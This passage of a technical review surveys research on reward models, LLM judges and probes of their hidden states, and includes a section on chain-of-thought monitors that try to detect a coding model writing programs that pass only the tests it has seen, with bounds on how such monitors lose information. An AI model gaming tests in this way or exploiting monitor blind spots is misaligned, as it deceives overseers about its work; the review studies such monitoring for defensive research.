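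Miao and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found that β = 0.1 with 128 numbers in S gave the best policy on harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended this work. It trained standard reward models and InfoRM on HH-RLHF, starting from four language models. The table shows the standard model's accuracy, then InfoRM's.

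| Starting model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7% | 62.1 → 63.3% | 40.6 → 46.9% | 57.6 → 60.2% | 72.9 → 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2% | 61.1 → 61.5% | 44.0 → 45.3% | 59.8 → 62.7% | 71.8 → 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1% | 61.8 → 62.2% | 47.9 → 50.4% | 60.3 → 61.1% | 73.7 → 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5% | 65.6 → 66.2% | 53.9 → 54.5% | 59.7 → 62.3% | 74.2 → 73.8% |

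(The HH-RLHF column averages the helpfulness and harmlessness halves. The TruthfulQA test is multiple choice, so 50% isn't the level of guessing.)

InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons on unfamiliar data, by two points on average. The average gain was 3.5 points for Llama2 but only 1.3 for Qwen2.5, the most accurate model to begin with. The results have no error bars, and several of the gains are under one point, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

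On HH-RLHF itself, the bottleneck made little difference except with Llama3. This is odd given the theory Miao and colleagues cite, in which an upper limit on the gap between training loss and test loss rises with I(X;S). That limit applies to new pairs from the same source as the training data, where InfoRM helped least. The results better fit the explanation that some shortcuts work throughout HH-RLHF but fail elsewhere, so dropping them helps only on other data.

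The extension also used the reward models to train policies, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's policy won 69.7% of comparisons with the standard model's policy and lost 5.9%. But when the standard model's policy had the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point, InfoRM's policy, without the penalty, won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. With Llama3-8B, it won 25.1% and lost 27.3%. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's policy still won, by 62.1% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5 and 63.1% to 12.1% with Llama3.

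Miao and colleagues attribute the weaker harmlessness results to the policy exploiting remaining flaws in the reward. They add a different penalty, which grows as S moves away from its usual values for the starting policy's responses. The bottleneck alone was not enough on the harmlessness prompts, but with this penalty InfoRM beat the standard model with its drift penalty by 33.9% to 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 42.1% to 18.8% for Llama3.

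Both studies report that policies trained with InfoRM write much shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model, and offer this as evidence that InfoRM filters out irrelevant information. The evidence is indirect, because a policy can write short answers for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### Splitting the representation in two

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested InfoRM on mathematics alongside their own method, CausalRM. Reinforcement learning with InfoRM reduced the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0% on problems like those in training, and from 80.0% to 49.9% on other sets. The policy wrote short answers because it often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format.

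CausalRM divides the representation into a part that should determine the score and a part that should not. Its encoder turns each hidden state into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, both noisy in the same way as S. Training combines four pressures:

- The score comes only from the causal part, which has to predict the labels.
- A KL penalty limits the information in both parts.
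- A decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from the two parts together, so the encoder can't simply throw everything away.
- An adversary tries to predict the label from the non-causal part. It learns to do this as well as it can, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

The names "causal" and "non-causal" can be misleading, because training separates the information that predicts the label from the information that doesn't, rather than reasons from shortcuts. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then encourages the encoder to put length in the causal part, where it also lowers the preference loss.

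Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factors can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, but only under strong conditions. The data must come from several environments in which the shortcuts vary while the reasons for the reward stay the same, and the learned causal part must have the same distribution in all of them. The training loss doesn't compare environments, so it doesn't enforce the second condition. They acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone is still an open problem.

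The experiments started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For dialogue, the training labels came from HH-RLHF. For mathematics, the preferred response was a correct solution and the rejected one was incorrect, so the intended criterion was clear. The baselines included GoalRM, which trains the hidden states with an additional objective that contrasts preferred and rejected responses.

| Reward model | Maths, familiar | Maths, unfamiliar | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, unfamiliar | Score falls when the answer becomes wrong |
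|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 29.1% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 86.1% |

The accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less. CausalRM leads in every column. InfoRM does about as well as the standard model on dialogue and slightly worse on mathematics, so this study doesn't reproduce its advantage on unfamiliar data. (The test sets were mostly different from those in the 2025 extension.)

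The last column comes from a direct test of how the final answer affects the score. Yang and colleagues took correct solutions, replaced only the final answer with a wrong one, and checked whether the score fell. A score that moved at random would fall half the time. InfoRM's fell in 29.1% of cases, so it often didn't move or moved the wrong way. When they instead replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, CausalRM's score rose in 86.6% of cases and InfoRM's in 27.6%. Both edits leave an answer that doesn't match the working, so a simple penalty for inconsistency can't explain CausalRM's results.

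The standard model and InfoRM differ by less than two points in accuracy on mathematics pairs, but in this test the standard model detects a changed answer more than twice as often. InfoRM must be ranking many pairs correctly using something other than the final answer.

### How much of the difference is the penalty

The comparison between CausalRM and InfoRM has a serious confound. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM with β = 0.1, the value that worked best in the original study, but that study used a different language model and no mathematics. They set CausalRM's penalty to 0.001, a hundred times weaker. In their sensitivity analysis, CausalRM starts to lose accuracy at values such as 0.01. InfoRM may therefore have ignored final answers because its penalty was too strong for the task.

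One ablation is meant to isolate the benefit of splitting the representation by removing only the split. The resulting variant scores 4.0 points lower on familiar mathematics problems and 3.1 lower on unfamiliar ones. But its accuracies match InfoRM's on every dataset, to the last decimal place. The researchers describe the variant as equivalent to InfoRM and seem to have reused InfoRM's results. If so, the ablation also changed the strength of the penalty, and we can't tell which change caused the loss. Running InfoRM with β = 0.001 would separate the two effects.

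Other ablations do support the penalties. Removing the penalty on the causal part lowered CausalRM's score by 2.8 points on familiar mathematics and 4.5 on unfamiliar problems. Removing both penalties lowered it by 9.7 and 11.0 points, leaving it well below a standard reward model. A bottleneck can therefore help when β suits the task, but the right value seems to vary a lot.

Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the dialogue data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training set. In the test set they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer helped predict which response was preferred. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar data fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

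These results are better than we would expect from the objectives. Exactly one response contains the phrase in 68% of training pairs, and in those pairs it is the preferred response 94% of the time. The phrase therefore provides about 0.46 bits about the label, more than twice what fully trained reward models usually extract from clean HH-RLHF text. Recording exactly which responses have it takes 1.9 bits, a penalty of only 0.19 bits with β = 0.1, so an ideal bottleneck would keep the phrase. InfoRM's relative robustness must come from something else, perhaps the noise in S or the short training run, and it might not extend to other shortcuts.

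CausalRM was also the least sensitive to length. Across groups of correct mathematics solutions sorted by length, the standard deviation of its average normalised score was 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods that the researchers had explicitly set up to ignore length.

### Features on either side of the bottleneck

None of these experiments examines S to find which features the bottleneck removed. Liu and Shukla did this in *Compression at a Cost* for reward models trained on safety preferences. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck and tracked which features survived at different values of β.

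The spurious features disappeared completely, which supports the main claim for InfoRM, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. On RewardBench, standard reward models scored higher on average than the best bottleneck model. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised safety auditors at the expense of general preference modelling.

This appears to contradict the 2025 extension, in which InfoRM gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench. The training data may explain the difference. HH-RLHF covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a bottleneck trained on it needs information about both to predict the labels well. With safety labels alone, the penalty removes information about what makes an answer helpful unless it also affects safety. The bottleneck would then be working as designed, and the lower score would reflect a mismatch between its training labels and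 a general benchmark. Training both kinds of reward model on both kinds of data, with the same range of β, would test this explanation.

The disappearance of a feature also needs a second check, because the property it represented may still affect the score. The autoencoder after the bottleneck learns its own features from a smaller, noisier representation, and it might spread the property over several features or have no feature for it. Probing for the property on both sides of the bottleneck would show how much usable information was lost. Editing the property in the text, as Yang and colleagues did with final answers, would show whether the score still responds to it.

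## What judges and monitors represent but do not report

InfoRM is designed to discard information before it computes a score, and every other judge or reward model discards some at its output. For example, Mistral-Small-24B computes 5,120 numbers per token at each of its 40 layers, but when it acts as a judge, users see only a verdict or a grade.

A verdict of "A" or "B" can carry all the information in a preference label, which is at most one bit. But the verdict doesn't indicate how likely it is to be right, and the model may have computed it from the wrong features. To recover more information, researchers can use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible grade, combine signals from several layers, or train a probe on the activations.

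### Stated and probability-weighted grades

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested how informative a stated grade is. They had 12 judge models grade the responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with some randomness in the sampling. A single grade matched the judge's most common grade for that response 70–80% of the time for the most consistent models and 40–50% of the time for the least consistent.

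The grades also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and the same grade in another 42.5%. For InternLM2.5-20B, the figures were 16.9% and 69%. With a coin toss to break ties, their accuracies would be 71% and 51%. (The preferences in this test came from GPT-4, not people.)

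Just before it writes a grade, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability-weighted grade is the average of the possible grades, weighted by these probabilities:

S = Σ n · p(n).

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% to grades 3, 4 and 5 for one response, and 30%, 60% and 10% for another. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.2 and 3.8. Calculating the average involves no sampling, so it also gives the same result every time.

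A probability-weighted grade still loses information, because a certain 4 and an even chance of 3 or 5 both give a grade of 4. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) keep the whole distribution when they combine several judges in *JudgeMoE*. They found that probability-weighted grades usually correlated better with human scores than the most likely grade did. With six small judges, varying each judge's weight by example gave an average rank correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge. The advantage over the single judge could be due to chance in this test. The equal-weights method also combined whole distributions, so the gain over it comes from varying the judges' weights, not from keeping the distribution.

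Girrbach and colleagues also asked models whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its rating. This method and weighted grades improved average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points over stated ten-point grades. But the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they correlated poorly with ratings of single responses. A small difference, such as 0.99 against 0.98, is enough to rank a pair correctly, but correlation also depends on the size of the differences. For single responses, stated ten-point grades did about as well as weighted ones. Where a model's output probabilities were poorly calibrated, probes on its hidden states recovered a more useful signal.

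### Combining layers

The logit lens takes a hidden state from an earlier layer of a model and applies the final steps that normally turn the last layer's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. For a judge model, the result approximates the grade it would give if it stopped at that layer. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that middle-to-upper layers often agree better with human judgements than the final layer does. Their method, LAGER, combines the scores for the possible grades across layers without changing the judge's weights, and it improved the correlation with human ratings.

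A method can improve a judge's agreement with human ratings without recovering lost information, because the judge's output may already contain that information on the wrong scale. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) provides a way to distinguish the two cases. It adds a small learned correction to a judge's hidden state at one layer to try to reproduce the full spread of ratings that several people gave the same item. Across 14 benchmarks, this reduced the average distance between the judge's distribution and the human one from 0.565 to 0.352, where zero means they are identical.

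The best method that adjusted only the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377. It achieved 88% of the improvement without using the judge's hidden state, so the remaining 0.025 is a better estimate of what the hidden state adds. This gain is small but consistent, since the hidden-state method came first on 13 of the 14 benchmarks.

### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram found a much larger gap on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better. They tested 50 open-weight judges, ran each pair of responses in both orders, and fitted small probes to the judges' activations.

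| Readout | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict from one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Logit-lens readings averaged over all layers | 0.461 |
| Probe on the logit-lens readings | 0.758 |
| Always choosing the shorter response | 0.799 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.846 |
| Probe on the hidden states, without surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

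The judges' median accuracy on LLMBar's easy pairs was 0.89, but 72% of them did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. Averaging over the two response orders lowered accuracy because the judges' preference for a position had partly masked their preference for longer responses. Averaging over the layers didn't help either, because the lens readings on these pairs were wrong at every depth. Recovering the correct preference therefore required a trained probe.

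The probe could have learned to pick the shorter response, which is right 80% of the time. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram regressed out nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probe. The probe still reached 0.686, and the logit-lens version reached 0.610 and beat its shuffled-label control for all 50 judges. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although unmeasured surface features might contribute.

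The gap between 0.456 and 0.846 measures a difference in agreement with people, but not how much information was lost, because verdicts that are reliably wrong are also informative. With balanced labels, the probe's accuracy of 0.846 implies at least 0.38 bits of information per label, and the 0.686 that remains after removing surface features implies at least about 0.10 bits. We can't infer how much information the verdicts contain from an average accuracy near 50%, because the average may combine judges that are usually right with judges that are usually wrong.

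### Eight benchmarks and the surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison with the same 50 judges on eight sets of paired responses. For each set, they also calculated a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the responses.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Logit-lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
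|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
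| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The logit-lens probe beat the single-order verdict on all eight datasets, by 0.117 on average. Its average advantage falls to 0.07 against the verdict averaged over both orders, which requires no labels or access to activations. LLMBar and RewardBench 2 account for over four-fifths of that remaining advantage. On HH-RLHF, both probes did worse than the averaged verdict. This may be a limit of the small probes, since Kirin's linear probe on another model reached 61.5% on the same dataset.

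The probe helped weak judges the most, raising the average for the weakest quarter from 0.50 to 0.65 and reducing their gap with the strongest quarter by more than half. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, where the hidden states of small models that generate text poorly still contain information about quality.

The surface-confound score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the logit-lens probe's gain over the single-order verdict (exact permutation test, p = 0.005). The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the score is above about 0.75, and otherwise averaging the two orders.

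Length may explain part of this correlation. The probe can read length from the activations and learn from its labels whether to favour longer or shorter responses. If length predicts the labels well, the probe will do well even if it learns nothing else. On RewardBench 2, nine surface features together predict 98% of the labels, and removing them leaves the probe only 0.086 above its shuffled-label control. If the control is close to 0.50, as on LLMBar, the probe would score about 0.59, below the averaged verdict's 0.684. Removing features that predict almost every label probably also removes much of the real difference in quality, so this doesn't prove that the probe relied on length. Still, LLMBar provides much better evidence of a recovered judgement than RewardBench 2.

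Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would have no advantage when a judge grades one response at a time, since the judge can't prefer one response to another for its length or position. They tested this on two sets of human rubric scores in Indian languages. On the first set, the rank correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judge's stated grade and 0.017 for the probe. On the second, the correlations were 0.013 and −0.053.

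These results match the prediction but hardly test it, because the stated grades were already unrelated to the human scores. The probe may also have had too little data to learn from, since each judge had only 80 scored examples. Lai and colleagues did find that using earlier layers helped when grading single responses. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't see this as a contradiction, because reading the activations should help whenever the error enters at the output, which also happens when grades are badly calibrated.

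### Human labels the judge never saw

Unlike the judge, the probe was trained on human labels. Its advantage might therefore come from learning each benchmark's scoring criterion, rather than from a judgement that the model had already made. The shuffled-label control can't rule this out, because shuffling removes the criterion along with everything else in the labels.

Tests on other benchmarks support the objection. Applying a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 lowered accuracy by 0.29. When Mukherjee and Sitaram held out each of the eight benchmarks in turn, a probe trained on the others beat the verdict on only one. A version pooled over datasets transferred, but gained only 0.03.

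In a comparison using six judges and four benchmarks, each method had the same budget of 256 human labels. The probe averaged 0.682, compared with 0.617 for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position, and 0.581 for a majority vote over five samples. The prompt and the majority vote don't learn from labels, so the equal budget doesn't make the comparison fair.

In a test with four judges, three benchmarks and 256 labels, fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised accuracy from 0.550 to 0.724, while the probe reached 0.634. With 3,349 labels, the probe scored 0.753 and a fully fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.659, below the original model's 0.700. The researchers hadn't tuned that training recipe, however, and don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning.

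The fairest test would fit a predictor to the same labels using only the judge's output probabilities. It could learn to reverse the verdicts, but it couldn't use information lost before the output. The closest result is from a "final-only" reader, which scored 0.582 on LLMBar, compared with 0.454 for the averaged verdict and 0.738 for a reader with every layer. On those figures, a little under half the gain would come from the labels and the rest from the earlier layers. This split is tentative because a caption elsewhere in the paper lists 0.582 as the result for the middle layers instead.

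A probe can learn from labels which evidence to use, but the labels can't add evidence to the judge's activations for a new pair of responses. The LLMBar result therefore shows that a judge's activations contain evidence about which response people chose, even when its verdict is wrong. It doesn't show that the judge reached the same conclusion as people and failed to report it.

### Predicting whether a verdict depends on order

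In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) avoid the problem of human labels by predicting the judge's own behaviour. They ran four judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders and recorded whether each judge switched to the other response. They then trained a linear probe to predict the switch from the hidden state just before the first verdict.

The judges switched their verdicts on 32% to 50% of pairs. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen pair with a switch a higher score than a randomly chosen pair without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe scored between 0.621 and 0.850. It beat, by 0.062 to 0.113, a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, output scores and choice with the difference in length. If a judge favours the first response, choosing that response is itself a sign that the verdict may flip.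 Among pairs where the judge had made the same choice, the probe's advantage was slightly larger, at 0.108 to 0.126.

Without retraining, the same probes scored 0.685 to 0.853 on MT-Bench. Mukherjee and Sitaram's preference probes mostly failed this kind of test, plausibly because sensitivity to order is a property of the judge, while the meaning of "better" changes with the benchmark. A developer could use the probe to choose which pairs to judge twice, though Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how much work this would save. A verdict with a low risk of switching can still be wrong. On pairs where the judges didn't switch, they agreed with the reference answer only 60% to 69% of the time.

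### What interventions do to the verdict

Probes can't show how a judge arrives at a bad verdict, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also used activation patching on 41 judges. They copied hidden states between runs with the two responses in opposite orders and checked whether the verdict changed. In the median judge, patching first changed the verdict on most pairs 58% of the way through the network. The logit lens couldn't read the final verdict until 91% of the way through. Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

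The middle layers therefore influence the verdict before the lens can read it. The measurement is coarse, with ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The copied state carries information about the responses' positions as well as their quality.

Other edits to the judges' internals located some of their biases. Removing the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Removing a length direction from the hidden states took the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. Removing the length bias therefore did not uncover a better verdict, and recovering the preference still required a separate readout.

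### Training a policy with more than the score

Reward models lose information at the output too. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that reward models' final scores have a rank correlation of 0.055 with human labels, compared with 0.355 for the best earlier layer. Picking the best of many layers tends to inflate the correlation. Huo and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from the last layer, though they used a trained probe and different data.

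A probe can label training data using information that the judge's verdicts lose. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small policy on LLMBar pairs labelled by a judge's verdicts, by a probe on the same judge, or by people. Accuracy on 80 test pairs was 0.463 with the verdicts, 0.787 with the probe labels and 0.825 with the human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already better, probe labels raised accuracy by at most 0.029.

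Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use the reward model's hidden states directly. In the training methods they modify, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Their method first adjusts the scores so that responses with similar hidden states get similar scores. For each pair of responses i and j, it computes a similarity K(i,j), which is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 as they move apart. It then solves

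(I + λL) x = r,

where r contains the original scores, x the adjusted ones, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the amount of smoothing. The matrix L has −K(i,j) in each off-diagonal position, and diagonal entries that make every row add up to zero.

Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0. The first two have almost identical hidden states, and the third is far from both. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are about 1.67, 1.33 and 0. The method removes about two-thirds of the gap between the first two scores as noise and leaves the third score almost unchanged.

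With Qwen2.5-7B and a standard training algorithm, the policy's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 36.3% to 42.9%. Moving every score towards the group average gave only 36.4%, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the gain. Measuring similarity by the scores themselves hardly helped, and measuring it by the policy's hidden states helped somewhat. Assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses produced a worse policy than ordinary training.

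These controls are good evidence that the hidden states contain useful information that the scores lack. But the win rates come from language model judges, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the new responses. Li and colleagues' adjustment also uses the hidden states only to determine which responses are similar. It still relies on the original scores to determine which are better, so if the reward model mistakenly gives every friendly answer a bonus, the adjustment can't detect the mistake.

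### Two ways a monitor can lose information

Some monitors read another model's reasoning and predict whether its output will have a certain property. For example, a developer might want to know whether a coding model will write a program that passes only the tests the model has seen. The monitor reads the prompt X and the reasoning C. It has to work out which output O the reasoning leads to, and then whether O has the property Y.

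Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define a separate error for each step:

- The information gap is the average of KL[π(O|X,C) ‖ q(O|X,C)], where π is the coding model's true distribution over outputs and q is the monitor's estimate of it. It is large when the monitor misreads what the reasoning implies.
- The elicitation error is the average of KL[g(Y|X,O) ‖ v(Y|X,O)], where g is the correct judgement of an output and v is the monitor's. It is large when the monitor misjudges the property even if it has the output right.

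For example, suppose the reasoning implies a 90% chance that the program only passes the visible tests, but the monitor estimates 50%. The information gap is 0.37 nats. Suppose the monitor would also assign only a 60% probability of cheating to such a program, which is certainly a cheat, but would judge an honest program correctly. The elicitation error is 0.46 nats. The monitor's overall probability of cheating is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so it doesn't raise an alarm. If it had interpreted the reasoning correctly, the probability would have been 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, just enough to raise one.

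Anwar and colleagues prove that the information gap and the elicitation error together limit how far the monitor's predictions can be from those of an ideal monitor. In the example, the actual distance is 0.79 nats and the limit is 0.83. If the distance is ε, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal monitor's. This guarantee is loose, because it limits the loss to 10 percentage points only if ε is at most 0.005 nats. If the monitor uses the monitored model itself to predict the output, the information gap is zero and only the elicitation error remains.

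Even an ideal monitor can't use information that the reasoning lacks. The information that the reasoning adds about the output splits into two parts:

I(O;C|X) = I(Y;C|X) + I(O;C|X,Y).

Only part of the information that reasoning provides about an output concerns the property being monitored. For instance, reasoning that determines which algorithm a program uses may contain nothing about whether the program cheats. Information about the output is therefore necessary for the reasoning to improve monitoring, but not sufficient.

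Anwar and colleagues estimated I(O;C|X) while training 7-billion-parameter models and compared it with a monitor's accuracy. When training rewarded both the task result and a favourable verdict from the monitor, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 for coding and 0.87 for mathematics, but −0.10 for translating theorems into formal language. The high correlations are limited evidence, because any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. Adding a reward for I(O;C|X) tested the relationship more directly. This kept monitor accuracy high in coding and mathematics, about level with a method that used the correct labels, but its effect on theorem translation was less clear.

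These results don't show how much of a monitor's error comes from the information gap and how much is elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be larger in current models. The definitions suggest how to check. If the monitor sees real outputs whose property is already known, any remaining error is elicitation error. To measure the information gap, a researcher can have the monitor predict outputs from the reasoning and subtract the monitored model's own log loss from the monitor's. Evidence that is present in a monitor's activations but doesn't affect its verdict would add to elicitation error, so a probe trained on labels for the property might reduce it.

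## Comparing representations and finding individual features

A probe measures only the property that its labels describe. Researchers use a similarity measure to compare a model's hidden states before and after training and see how much the model has changed overall. They use sparse autoencoders to break the states into features and see which separate properties the states contain. Both methods can run without preference labels, so their results may have little to do with preferences.

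### Three measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' representations of the same inputs. Put one model's hidden states in a matrix X, with one row per input, and the other model's in a matrix Y. After subtracting the average from each column, the linear version is

CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if nothing in one correlates with anything in the other. Because the formula squares the covariances, the directions in which the states vary most dominate the result.

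For example, suppose a model represents each of four responses with two numbers. One encodes the topic, and the other is +1 if people prefer the response and −1 if they don't:

(10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1).

Another model stores only the topic number. Then XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY is 400, and YᵀX is (400, 0), so

CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) × 400) = 0.99995.

A linear probe on the full model predicts all four preferences, while no predictor given only the topic can do better than guessing. The topic-only model has lost the entire bit of preference information, yet its CKA with the full model is almost exactly 1. A model that stored only the preference number would keep the whole bit and have a CKA of 0.01 with the full model. Stretching the preference number from ±1 to ±10 loses no information but lowers CKA to 0.71.

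Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose values correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found. Stretching a representation along a direction doesn't change the correlations. In the example, CCA matches the topic perfectly but finds nothing that correlates with the preference, so the average correlation over the full model's two directions is 0.5. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, however, losing one direction would lower the average by only about 0.0002. CCA also needs many more inputs than dimensions, because otherwise it can find perfect matches between unrelated representations. A common remedy is to discard low-variance directions beforehand, but in the example this would discard the preference.

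Representational similarity analysis calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two representations, then correlates the two lists of distances. One list can come from people's ratings of how similar the inputs are, though noise in the ratings limits how high the correlation can be. In the example, the correlation is above 0.999 because the topic determines nearly all of the distances.

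### Drift in weak-to-strong reward models

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used CKA and CCA to measure how far reward models had drifted from their pretrained states, and used a linear probe to test separately for preference information. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

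The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the original labels in half of the HelpSteer3 training data. They used it to estimate the probability of each preference in the other half, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using only those estimates as labels. They tested the larger model on HelpSteer3 and, without further training, on UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

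With this procedure, called naive training in the study, the larger model scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. ANCHOR, the study's own method, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the model's final-layer states and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It raised the two scores to 77.6% and 61.2%.

Most of the drift was in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced it. The penalty acts on distance directly, so this reduction confirms that the penalty worked but isn't evidence about preferences. A penalty a hundred times stronger kept the states closer to the pretrained ones but lowered accuracy to 76.6% on HelpSteer3 and 58.2% on Anthropic Helpful.

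For the separate test, the researchers froze each model, trained the same linear probe on the original HelpSteer3 labels, and applied it to all three datasets.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| Naive, plus a loss that encourages confident predictions | 70.19% | 58.96% | 70.05% |
| ANCHOR | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |
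| ANCHOR's gain over naive (points) | 4.12 | 4.89 | 0.92 |

The gain on UltraFeedback is no larger than the sampling error of a single accuracy measurement on its 1,728 test pairs. The comparison also leaves out the pretrained model, so it can't show whether ANCHOR preserved preference information or made it easier to learn. And the probe didn't extract everything a linear predictor could, since the naive model's own reward head, which is also linear, scored 4.7 points higher on HelpSteer3.

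The researchers caution that a state closer to the pretrained one doesn't necessarily contain more information about preferences, and that the probe can't separate refusals, verbosity and other causes of a preference. In their Anthropic Helpful data, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs, so always choosing the longer response would do about as well as the probe on ANCHOR's states. The 4.89-point gain could therefore reflect better information about quality, length, or both.

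The location of drift also doesn't reliably show which layers matter. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the output, and confirmed with activation patching that disrupting the top-ranked connections did far more damage than disrupting random ones. The layers that changed most were largely not the layers with the most important components. They didn't test reward models, but their result is a reason to be cautious about inferring what training taught a model from where it drifted.

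### How sparse autoencoders divide a hidden state

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset b to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of W_dec is a direction in the hidden state, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a piece of code.

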